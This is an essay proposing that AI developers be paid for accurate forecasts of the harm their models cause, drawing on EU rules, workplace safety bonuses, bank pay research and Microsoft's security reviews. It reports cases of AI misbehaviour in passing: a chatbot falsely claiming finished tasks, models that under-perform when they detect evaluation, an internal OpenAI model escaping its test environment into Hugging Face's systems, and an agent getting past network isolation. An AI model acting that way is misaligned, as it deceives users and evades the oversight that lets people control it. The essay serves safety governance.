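# Paying AI developers for accurate forecasts of the harm their products cause

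## What paying for accurate forecasts of harm means

Forecast-based pay is a proposal for companies that build AI. A developer's pay or promotion would depend partly on how accurately they forecast the harms of the product they were building, whether they predicted a lot of harm or a little.

A month before a chatbot's release, an engineer might find in tests that the new model sometimes tells users it has finished a task when it has not. The engineer predicts that the model will do this in 12 of every 100,000 responses. Three weeks after release, the company measures the rate in real use. Part of the engineer's bonus depends on the gap between the predicted and measured rates. The engineer receives the full amount if the measured rate is 12 and less if it is 40. The engineer also receives less if it is 2, because overestimating the rate is an error too.

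The rate itself does not affect the bonus. An engineer who forecast 40 and saw 40 earns the same bonus as one who forecast 2 and saw 2, although the first engineer's product misbehaved twenty times as often. This is because the company is paying for information before the release, while managers can still delay the model, add safeguards or decide that the rate is tolerable.

The measured figure in the example is a production rate, which is how often a misbehaviour occurs in real use, usually per 100,000 model responses. Deployment means putting a model to use, with the public or with the company's own staff. Deployment harm is harm that occurs from then on, or a measured misbehaviour that stands in for it. For example, a false report of a finished task may hurt nobody, but companies can count it, unlike most of the injuries it might lead to.

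### What a forecast has to contain

The engineer's 12 is a forecast of a rate. The engineer could also express the same belief as a probability forecast, which gives the chance that a stated event will happen. For example, the engineer might give a 70% chance that the rate will exceed 10 per 100,000. Probability forecasts suit rare and serious harms better, since often the only thing to observe is whether the harm occurred.

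A single probability forecast is hard to judge. If the engineer gave an event a 70% chance and it did not happen, the engineer may have judged badly or been unlucky. Many forecasts together reveal calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten of them occur.

Calibration alone should not earn anyone a bonus. Suppose one release in five leads to a certain kind of incident. Someone who forecasts "20%" before every release will be well calibrated but won't help the company tell which releases are riskier. A scheme therefore needs a baseline, a simple forecast such as the last release's rate, that a paid forecaster has to beat. If the previous model misbehaved at a rate of 10 per 100,000 and the new one misbehaves at 15, an engineer who forecast 12 missed by 3 and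 beat the baseline, which missed by 5. If the new rate had been 10, the baseline would have been exact and the engineer would have done worse.

The measured rate also varies by chance. If the true rate is 12 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 responses will contain 12 cases on average, but about three times in ten it will contain 8 or fewer, or 16 or more. If a company bases payments on samples this small, they will depend partly on luck. With ten million responses, the typical error shrinks to a fraction of 1 per 100,000.

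Before a release, companies also run evaluations, in which they give the model set tasks or hostile prompts and count the failures. The results are not yet forecasts of harm in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts to provoke failures. A 4% failure rate in a test may go with a far lower rate among ordinary users, and the test may miss failures that nobody thought to look for. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, whose safety rules appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an evaluation has external validity if its results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. The code's glossary entry for "deception" also covers models that detect an evaluation and under-perform. Estimating a rate in real use from a test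 result therefore takes judgement, which forecast-based pay would reward. OpenAI has published a study of such forecasts.

### Why ask the people who build the model

Outsiders could make these forecasts too, and some would be better forecasters, but they lack the information developers have. In the weeks before a release, developers can use the model, read its test results and look at private data on how customers used the previous version. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade nine AI companies, reports that OpenAI's employees can read summaries of the test results that go to its Safety Advisory Group, within confidentiality limits. It also reports that Anthropic shares unredacted versions of its risk reports with a large number of employees. The institute writes that it examines whistleblower policies because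 AI development creates "unique risks that only insiders can identify".

According to the EU code, information about what may have led to a serious incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident. A dated forecast is a written record of what an employee believed beforehand, and nobody can improve it later.

Access to a model doesn't necessarily make a developer good at forecasting the harm it will cause. An engineer may know the model very well and still have little idea what several million users will ask of it.

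Under present pay, even an engineer with a good estimate has little reason to state it precisely. Fortune (2026) reported base salaries above $400,000 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and an engineer earns the same salary whether they write "12 in 100,000" or "some residual risk remains". Equity is a larger sum; EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives the gross value of the company's options and stock units at the offer price. Equity gives staff a reason to avoid a disaster that would collapse the share price. But if a harm is moderate, embarrassing a product without threatening the company, a shareholder probably gains more from launching on time than from an exact warning.

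Promotion may create the same incentive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a launch that the safety team wants to delay for more testing, while sales wants to go ahead and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter. Unless the board accepts the delay, he writes, the safety team ends up arguing with "people whose targets depend on the launch". He advises boards to model a 90-day delay in advance, including its effect on compensation. Because the example is hypothetical and AI laboratories publish little about how they promote people, how much launches affect careers there is a guess, though a plausible one. In such a setting, an engineer who quantifies a misbehaviour gives an argument to those who want a delay, and takes the blame if the number proves wrong. A vague warning is safer for the engineer because no measurement can refute it.

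*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, an earlier proposal posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2024, argued that equity gives the people who assess a company's risks a conflict of interest and that cash would not. One reader replied that companies might pay in equity because they lack the cash. That objection is weaker for a company that pays the salaries just mentioned. Cash removes a reason to understate harm, but a flat salary gives evaluators no reason to be exact, since it pays the same however careful their estimates are.

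### The European code's clause on incentives

The closest thing to official support for the idea is one line in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

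The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it, it was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed it as an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while those that don't must show by other means that they meet their legal duties. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. However, the Code's objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

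Under Measure 8.3 of the safety chapter, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the measure lists seven example indicators. Most concern matters such as leadership, open challenge of decisions, reporting channels and protection from retaliation. The third is that signatories set incentives, and give the staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk enough independence, "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment" of that risk.

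The clause contains no pay formula and doesn't mention bonuses, scores or forecasts. Because its seven items are examples joined by "and/or", a signatory could argue that it meets the measure without changing anyone's pay. The clause's two aims also suggest different schemes. Discouraging excessive risk-taking suggests pay that falls when harm occurs or when someone skips a precaution. Encouraging unbiased assessment suggests pay for accuracy, since an accuracy score penalises estimates that are too high as well as those that are too low. The clause covers only systemic risk, so it would mostly not apply to a chatbot falsely reporting that it had finished a task. A company could cite Measure 8.3 in support of forecast-based pay, but could not claim that the measure requires it.

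Measure 1.1 already requires signatories to make one kind of forecast. For each systemic risk they have divided into tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give the estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The measure does not require anyone to score the estimates afterwards. The forecaster is the company, and no individual is named or has a bonus that depends on the estimate's accuracy.

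To address biased assessment, the Code relies more on separating duties than on pay. Under the arrangement Measure 8.1 sets out for larger companies, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. Forecast-based pay leaves the people who build the products in their jobs and gives them a reason to report what they know. The two approaches are compatible, and the independent executive would be an obvious person to score the forecasts.

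### What AI companies disclose

As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have announced forecast-based pay. Little public information exists about pay and safety in general. The safety index's section on risk culture includes a summary of Measure 8.3 that lists incentives among its examples, but the company entries beside it contain nothing about bonuses or promotion. They describe reporting channels, protection for staff who use them, and safety teams. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its own safety policy, which can go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer in charge of that policy. OpenAI tracks and investigates the concerns its staff raise.

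The index doesn't mention such pay, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because none of its 37 indicators concerns pay and the accompanying survey had no question about it. The survey covers whistleblowing, external testing, internal deployment, and safety practices and teams. Equity comes up once, where the Future of Life Institute recalls public disputes at OpenAI over non-disparagement and equity clawback clauses.

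Two planned disclosures come closer to forecasting. In its risk management framework, xAI says it intends to publish an employee survey on important future developments in AI. Anthropic plans to include a review of past reports and decisions in its risk reports. Neither company has described a score for individuals.

Listed companies must disclose how they pay their top executives in the proxy statements they send to shareholders. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans*, written for the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found 58 companies (2%) that had included AI in executive incentives. Only about seven of the 58 (12%) used an explicit AI metric. Most rewarded adoption. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social component of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption and use, weighted at roughly 5%. In the example closest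 to safety, an executive's personal goals include setting guidelines for AI use and managing the associated risks. That is pay for conduct, and Haggerty describes no measure of forecast accuracy. His examples come from firms that use AI, such as insurers and retailers, and proxy statements cover only executives, so the review was very unlikely to find a scheme for engineers at a laboratory.

Anthropic filed to go public only in October 2026, too late for that review. Drawing on the filing, Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, each receive a $1.4 million salary and stock units that vest quarterly over several years, provided they remain employed. By contrast, SpaceX tied two share awards for Elon Musk to milestones in market value and added a further condition to each,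 a human colony on Mars for one and data centres in space for the other, so boards can evidently tie pay to unusual outcomes when they want to.

Anthropic has tried to keep financial interests from influencing judgement at the top of the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. That arrangement does not reward an engineer whose warning turns out to be right. A laboratory could, however, run a private bonus plan that does not appear in any of these documents.

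The designer of such a scheme first has to decide whether to pay for accuracy at all, rather than for fewer harms or careful conduct. The designer then chooses which harms to cover and sets rules for settling each question, meaning deciding what the true answer was. The next steps are to find out whether developers can predict those harms well enough to be worth paying, pick a scoring formula, and convert scores into money and rank. The scheme also needs defences against gaming and a way to treat forecasts that change the events they describe. An internal prediction market, in which staff trade contracts on the outcomes, might replace individual scores. Finally, the designer decides how to run the trial and who sees the numbers.

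## Paying for fewer harms, careful conduct or accurate forecasts

A company that wants its engineers to take deployment harm seriously will probably think first of outcome-based pay, which pays them more when less harm occurs. The engineer with the chatbot would get the full bonus if the measured rate of false reports were 2 per 100,000 and nothing if it were 40, whatever the forecast had been. Conduct-based pay depends on whether a reviewer thinks the engineer followed careful practice, such as running the agreed tests and fixing the faults they uncovered. Forecast-based pay depends only on how close the forecast was to the measured rate, however high that rate was and however careful the engineer had been.

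Factories, oil companies, banks and software firms have tried paying for fewer harms and for careful conduct. Paying for accurate forecasts of harm has no comparable record, so the argument for it rests partly on how the other two have gone wrong.

### Bonuses for low injury rates

Outcome-based pay needs a count of harms, and the people whose bonuses depend on the count often have some control over it. In a factory, the count comes largely from workers' own reports. Suppose every member of a crew gets a prize after a month without injuries. A worker who sprains a wrist on the 28th can either report it and lose the crew the prize, or strap it up and keep quiet. Keeping quiet lowers the recorded injury rate without making the factory safer. An engineer at an AI company would have a similar choice when deciding whether a user's complaint counts as an incident.

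There is less evidence on how often this happens than the argument's popularity suggests. In 2012 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found only six studies of the effects of safety incentive programmes. Two examined whether the programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found a relationship. Experts and industry officials still suspected that programmes rewarding low injury rates discourage reporting. *Under-reporting of Work-related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky and colleagues, 1999) found that fewer than 5% of the industrial workers surveyed had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, while more than 85% had work-related symptoms. Their managers wanted to reach a goal of no reported injuries, and some workers feared reprisals. The survey shows that official counts can miss most of the harm, but it can't separate the effect of bonuses from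 that of hostile managers. Injury bonuses probably reduce reports more than they reduce injuries, but this hasn't been proven.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has changed how far it acts on this suspicion. In 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Safety incentive programs*, it said that an employer who withheld a cash prize because a worker had reported an injury would break its rules. Two years later an OSHA memorandum by Stille (2018), *Clarification of OSHA’s Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, allowed employers to withhold such prizes if they took adequate precautions to make sure that workers felt free to report. Under the memorandum, a written promise not to retaliate may not be enough, particularly when a worker who reports an injury loses a substantial reward. It suggests that employers also reward staff for identifying unsafe conditions, train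 them in their reporting rights and measure their willingness to report. Programmes that reward workers for reporting hazards and near-misses are always allowed. OSHA therefore lets employers use outcome-based pay but prefers that they add some conduct-based pay to help keep injury counts accurate.

A company can also count injuries honestly and still learn little about its chance of a disaster. The BP refinery in Texas City paid workers bonuses for low rates of injury and illness before an explosion there in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) adds that a later study found workers at the refinery had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

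Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and began one of the largest oil spills in history. In its proxy statement the following spring, the company claimed an "exemplary statistical safety record" for 2010 and called it the company's best year ever for safety. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for executives' annual bonuses, and the executives received about two-thirds of the possible safety bonus. After a public outcry, they gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

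The statistic behind this offensive statement may well have been correct. Transocean measured safety partly by its rate of recordable incidents, which is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked. A company with 18,000 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year would have about 144 cases a year at a rate of 0.8. Nine deaths add nine cases, and a fall in minor injuries such as cut hands and twisted ankles can more than offset them. AI companies could repeat this mistake by paying for a low overall rate of misbehaviour, since one case in which a model helped someone attack a hospital would barely change a total that included thousands of trivial false reports.

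Paying teams to avoid disasters is a weak incentive for care, because disasters are rare. Suppose a careful team's product has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, a careless team's has a 4% chance, and each team member loses a $50,000 bonus if an incident happens. Carelessness then costs a team member $1,000 a year on average, which is well below what launching a month earlier is worth to their career. The careless team also collects its bonuses in 96 years out of 100, so its managers will probably conclude that it is doing fine. The company could raise the penalty, but it cannot take back much more than it has paid, and the damage from a serious incident could exceed the lifetime earnings of everyone on the team.

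### What banks learned from paying loan officers

Loan officers resemble AI developers more closely than refinery workers do. They assess a risk before a decision, they know things about the case that their managers don't, and the losses come later. Banks have also paid them in very different ways, and economists have run experiments on the effects.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited 209 loan officers from commercial banks in India. The officers decided which applications to approve from a set of real past loans, and the researchers already knew whether each borrower had repaid. Under one contract, officers were paid a bonus for every loan they approved, whether or not it had been repaid. Under another, they earned a large reward for approving a loan that had been repaid and a penalty for approving one that had gone bad. Officers on the second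 contract put more effort into examining the files and made more profitable decisions.

Two common features of bank pay weakened the effect. The incentive became much less effective when the researchers delayed payment by about three months. It also weakened when officers did not have to bear the losses from bad loans. Bank employees normally do not bear such losses, and engineers at an AI company would not either.

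The officers also rated the risk of each application, and they judged the same loans to be less risky when their contract was more permissive. They were trained professionals, many with long experience. If pay for approvals can change how an experienced lender reads a file, then pay and promotion for launches may change how an engineer reads a test result, without any conscious dishonesty. A company that kept those incentives and asked its engineers for their honest opinion might get one that was sincere but too optimistic.

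The stakes in the experiment were small and the borrowers had already repaid or defaulted, so it helps to look for the same pattern in a working bank. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a large American bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on lending volume and kept others on salary. The officers on volume pay lent roughly 30% more, and the default rate on their loans rose by about a quarter. Their applicants looked good on paper, but the officers and their managers had stopped discounting applications that looked better than they were, so the bank lost judgement that a credit score doesn't capture. An AI developer's sense that a model is "a bit off" is the same kind of information, and pay for launching on time would discourage its use in the same way.

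In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, set standards under which banks should defer about 40% to 60% of senior bankers' bonuses over at least three years. Banks also had to be able to cancel the unpaid part if losses emerged, and many regulators added clawback, which lets a bank demand the return of money it has already paid. Britain went further than most, with waits of up to eight years for the most senior bankers. It then removed its cap on bonuses in 2023, and in October 2025 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority cut the longest wait to four years.

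It is unclear whether deferral and clawback made banks safer, because they arrived alongside higher capital requirements, new stress tests and tougher supervision, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Theory is ambiguous too. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank that rewrites its contracts in response to such rules. In the model, moderate deferral can increase a manager's effort to control risk under certain conditions, but stringent deferral backfires. Officers in the Indian experiment also worked less hard for money they would receive later. Delay is therefore a drawback of any scheme that waits to see what happened before paying, including a forecast bonus.

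### Microsoft's security reviews

When outcomes are rare, slow to appear and easy to conceal, a company can pay for careful work instead. Microsoft has made the largest recent attempt to do this in software. In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers broke into the email of more than 500 people and 22 organisations, including senior US officials, and a federal review board later called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". In August 2024, according to GeekWire, the company gave every employee a "Security Core Priority", a commitment they would discuss with a manager at each performance review. Part of it was the same for everyone, and employees could add a section suited to their own role. Technical staff had to build security into a product's design from the start and follow established security practices, among other things, according to The Verge Today's *Microsoft security performance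 reviews employees top priority*.

Microsoft's scheme is a loose form of conduct-based pay. Reviews affect bonuses at Microsoft, but the company did not tell GeekWire how much the new security priority could change anyone's pay. In the memo announcing the scheme, the company said it was "not a check-the-box compliance exercise". When conduct-based pay fails, it has usually become such an exercise. A reviewer sees what an employee has written about their security work but may never find out whether that work made the product safer, so the employee learns to describe it well.

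Microsoft has since relaxed the requirement. *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article in The Verge, reports that the company simplified its review form in November 2025 and dropped the question "What impact did your actions have in contributing to a more secure Microsoft?" Employees must now set at least one goal that concerns security. So every employee's review has included security since 2024, but the detailed version lasted little more than a year.

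Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) describes a new security category worth 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's target cash bonus. The board scored him at 140% for security, out of a maximum of 200%. His target bonus was $7.5 million, three times his $2.5 million salary, so the security category paid about $1.05 million. Windows Central put his total pay for the year at $96.5 million, so a security score of zero would have reduced it by about 1%. His target stock award of $50 million depended on revenue growth in Microsoft's cloud, consumer and Xbox businesses, adjusted for shareholder returns.

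The board's reasons for the 140% include the size of the security programme, progress in hardening systems, a new European security programme, work with governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. They do not include a count of breaches or an estimate of how likely another was. A board that wants to reward effort may reasonably choose this kind of evidence, but it makes generous scoring easy, since nearly every large company can list things it has done. A year later Nadella's pay fell by about 6%, to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue reduced the cash bonus.

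Microsoft also publishes progress reports on its Secure Future Initiative, the wider programme to which the review requirement belongs. The reports mostly count protective work:

| Report | Examples of what it measures |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 50,000 employees took part in a security academy; 99% completed core security courses |
| November 2025 | sign-in protection that resists phishing covered 99.6% of employees and devices; engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024 |
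| July 2026 | the same kind of sign-in protection covered 99.97% of user and device pairs; more than 732,000 resources were closed to public access; over 550,000 serious flaws in open-source code were fixed |

The academy and course figures appear in Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*, and the later figures appear in two posts called *Securing our future*, by Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the initiative's own objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

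This is probably real and valuable work, but the figures cannot show that tying reviews to security caused any of it. Every employee got the new priority at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. By the April 2025 report, Microsoft had also put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work on security full-time for 11 months, which would have produced most of these improvements regardless of what was on the review form. Sign-in coverage rose between November 2025 and July 2026, after the company had removed the detailed security question, although staff still had a security goal. The figures in the reports mostly measure precautions, whereas customers care about successful attacks, which also depend on what attackers do. Microsoft could have learned more by introducing the priority in half its product groups six months before the rest and comparing the serious flaws that outsiders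 then found in each half.

Conduct-based pay would also be difficult for AI developers because careful practice for a new AI model is partly unknown. Security engineers have decades of practice to draw on, so a reviewer can check whether someone rotated a password or closed an open port. With a new model, a reviewer can confirm that an engineer ran every test on the list without knowing whether the list covers the way the model will go wrong.

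### What changes when accuracy earns the money

An engineer who has forecast a high rate of harm loses money under forecast-based pay if the harm goes unrecorded. Suppose the engineer predicts 40 false reports per 100,000 and the monitoring team records only 5 because it chose a bad threshold. Under outcome-based pay, the engineer would keep quiet and collect the bonus. Under forecast-based pay, the engineer has a strong reason to show the team the missing cases. This incentive works only for harm that somebody predicted. An engineer who forecast 2 would still want the log to show 2, so scored forecasters may try to hide harms from measurement.

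Forecast-based pay also suits people who cannot prevent the harm they know about. A tester may find that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Portuguese but have no authority to delay the launch or retrain the model. Outcome-based pay would punish the tester for other people's decisions or reward them for luck. Conduct-based pay could reward the tester for filing a report, but it would pay the same for a vague report as for an accurate one. The tester can still estimate how often the model will give such advice and how bad the results will be, and a bonus for accuracy would pay for doing that well.

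Paying for accuracy may also counteract the optimism that the Indian loan officers displayed. Their risk ratings changed with how they were paid, so paying them for accurate ratings would presumably have made the ratings more accurate. Cole, Kanz and Klapper did not test such a contract, so this is a guess based on their result.

The main objection to paying for accurate forecasts is that a perfect forecast of a disaster earns the highest score. If a Transocean manager had written in early 2010 that the Deepwater Horizon had a 30% chance of a blowout that year, when colleagues put it at 1%, forecast-based pay would have given the manager one of the company's largest bonuses for 2010. The families of the dead would have found this as hard to accept as the bonuses the executives did receive, and a board might refuse to pay.

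The company would have received the 30% estimate in time to stop drilling, and an estimate that prevents a blowout is worth almost any price. But forecast-based pay gives nobody a reason to act on the estimate. If the managers who read forecasts still earn their bonuses by drilling or launching on schedule, the company will have accurate forecasts of disasters it did nothing to prevent. Forecast-based pay can also penalize forecasters for reducing harm. An engineer who has predicted 40 false reports per 100,000 and then finds a way to cut the rate to 10 with an afternoon's work would lose money by doing so.

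A third objection is that a developer who earns a bonus for forecasts will spend hours on forecasting, and may take some of those hours from prevention. Economists have studied, in general form, whether this problem matters enough to abandon the scheme.

### When to combine them

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the employee moves effort towards them and away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test technique and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which no test measures. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be the best contract in such jobs, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

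Applied to a developer, the measured task is forecasting and the unmeasured one is prevention. If the company pays only for forecasts, their model gives the best strength of the bonus as

**a = (F − k × P) / (1 + r × v × c)**

Here *F* is what an extra hour of forecasting is worth to the company, and *P* is what an extra hour of prevention is worth. *k* is how many hours of prevention the developer gives up for each extra hour of forecasting. The denominator makes the bonus weaker when the developer dislikes risk (*r*), when the score contains a lot of luck (*v*) and when extra effort quickly becomes burdensome (*c*). In the model, the developer does some prevention even without a bonus, out of professional pride or concern for users. Otherwise the bonus would have no prevention to displace.

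Whether the company should pay for forecasts depends mostly on the top of the fraction. Suppose an hour of prevention is worth three times as much as an hour of forecasting, so that *F* is 1 and *P* is 3. If each hour of forecasting takes half an hour from prevention, the top is 1 − 1.5, which is negative, and the company should not pay for forecasts. If it takes only six minutes, the top is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, and a bonus makes sense. The top is zero when each hour of forecasting takes 20 minutes from prevention.

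Forecasting may also make prevention easier. To estimate how often a chatbot will falsely report that it has finished a task, an engineer has to read many conversations in which it did so, and will probably end up with some idea why. If forecasting does help prevention, *k* is negative and the company should pay more for forecasts than they are worth on their own. I would expect this effect when an engineer investigates a specific misbehaviour, and much less when one hurriedly fills in forty probabilities. Nobody has measured *k* for AI developers. A company could estimate it roughly by asking for a few forecasts and checking whether its engineers then fix more or fewer faults.

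When forecasting does compete with prevention, the company can pay for both. Holmström and Milgrom found that when tasks compete for a worker's attention, a stronger incentive for one should come with a stronger incentive for the other, so a company that raises the forecast bonus should also raise the reward for prevention. The designer then has to decide whether to judge prevention by its outcomes or by the engineer's conduct.

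Paying for fewer harms brings back the problem of the factory crew. Suppose the engineer who forecast 40 loses $100 for each point by which the recorded rate misses the forecast, and another $60 for each point of the rate. Lowering the rate from 40 to 10 costs the engineer $3,000 in accuracy and earns back $1,800, so the engineer is $1,200 better off leaving the fault alone. If the company raises the $60 to $150, the fix earns back $4,500 and the engineer gains $1,500 by making it. But the engineer would gain the same $1,500 by keeping 30 of the 40 cases out of the log. Any outcome payment large enough to make the fix worthwhile also makes hiding cases worthwhile, so a company should add one only if someone other than the engineer counts the cases.

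A conduct payment avoids this because a reviewer can inspect the repair. The company could pay the engineer for a documented fix and score a new forecast made after the fix. Reviewers are good at judging a repair once someone has found the fault, and paying for accurate forecasts rewards people for finding faults that nobody has listed.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. A company that followed this advice would give testers and risk evaluators a substantial forecast bonus, since they do little prevention work that the bonus could lead them to neglect. Engineers who can change the model would earn most of their variable pay through conduct reviews and a smaller part through forecasts. The executives who decide whether to launch should not earn a bonus for accuracy alone, because they can act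 on the forecasts. Deferred pay that the company can cancel after a serious incident makes more sense for them, although the evidence from banking is thin.

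## Choosing which harms to ask about and how answers are settled

A company can pay for accurate forecasts only if someone can later establish the true answers. Suppose a manager asks the engineers, "Will the new model deceive users in harmful ways after launch?" Most will say yes, and they will be right, because a model that talks to millions of people will badly mislead at least one of them. The answer would be the same for a good model and a terrible one. The wording also leaves unclear whether "deceive" requires intent and how bad "harmful" is. "After launch" has no end date, so a "no" could never be final.

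A repaired version might read: "In the 30 days after public release, how many of every 100,000 responses in the consumer app will tell a user that a task is finished when the activity log shows it is not?" This specifies a rate, a product and a time window. The company writes the rule for settling the question at the same time. Under that rule, a measurement team outside the product group determines the answer from a random sample of ten million responses. Forecasters have ten working days to object to the result, after which an internal auditor makes a final decision.

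The repaired question is much narrower than the manager's worry, since it leaves out flattery, invented sources and false claims about what the model can do. The manager can add questions about those, but engineers who have to answer forty questions will probably answer most of them carelessly.

The product needs to be defined carefully, because the definition can change the answer. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's safety procedures, reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. If a question had asked in June whether "one of our models" would break into another company that summer, the answer would have been yes, but the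 same break-in would have left the answer at no if the question had covered only the next public release.

The rule for settling a question also has to cover missing evidence. If a lost log counts as "no harm", people gain by losing logs. If the company cancels the question, anyone heading for a bad score avoids it. Paying nobody for that question is harsh on forecasters who weren't at fault, but no forecaster gains by losing a log.

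### Misbehaviours that companies can count

Questions about frequent misbehaviours are the best ones to ask because they settle within weeks and have numerical answers, so a forecast can be nearly right. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists several sources of data on these misbehaviours, including fixed tests, monitoring of staff use and deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations through an unreleased model. Tests and simulations help people make forecasts, but a company needs records of real use to settle them. OpenAI has these records, since it monitors its most advanced models in almost all internal and external use, according to 日本時事新聞.

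No team can read ten million responses, so a classifier, usually another AI model, labels them. The company should choose the classifier before anyone forecasts and not change it afterward, as OpenAI did in its forecasting study, because switching to a more sensitive one would make the new model look worse than the old one.

People still have to check the labels. At a rate of 12 per 100,000, ten million responses contain about 1,200 flagged cases, and a team can read 400 of them to see how many are false alarms. Missed cases are harder to find. Even if the classifier misses as many cases as it catches, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses will contain only 0.12 missed cases on average. Reviewers should therefore look for them mostly among responses the classifier nearly flagged.

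### Serious incidents and near misses

Developers would give probability forecasts for the much rarer incidents that a company must report to a regulator. The EU code, in Zacherl's edition, sorts these incidents by how soon the company must send a first report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most advanced models. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights obligations or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

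With these categories, a company doesn't have to write its own definitions, and a judge has standard paperwork to use. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission issued a standard form on 4 November 2025. The question should cite the code's Measure 9.3 by name, because "serious incident" has more than one meaning in EU law. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on the term covers only high-risk AI systems, which have their own reporting duty, and not general-purpose models.

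The reporting deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents will have few to report. First reports can also be wrong, and a final report may not arrive until 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. A question should therefore name a settlement date and use the latest report available by then.

Most releases will produce no serious incident, which leaves little to score. Near misses are more common, but the code defines one as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". That definition is too loose to base a bonus on, because almost anything could have led to something worse.

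A company can make the definition more precise by tying it to failures of its safeguards. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI research agent exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. Engineers could argue for a long time about whether this could have become a serious incident, but not about whether the agent got past its isolation and reached the internet. OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, so its records would settle whether a safeguard had failed.

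A question about near misses should also count full incidents. Otherwise, if the agent does real damage, the answer to "Will there be a near miss?" is no.

Outside data on near misses is scarce. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses. The paper proposed that developers report near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. Until they do, a company's baseline can come only from its own past releases.

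### Harms that may not happen for years

The worst harms are the hardest to ask about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that before deployment, the company estimates how severe and how likely harm would be from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With luck, none of these harms will occur during an engineer's time at the company, so an estimate that is far too low will look right for years.

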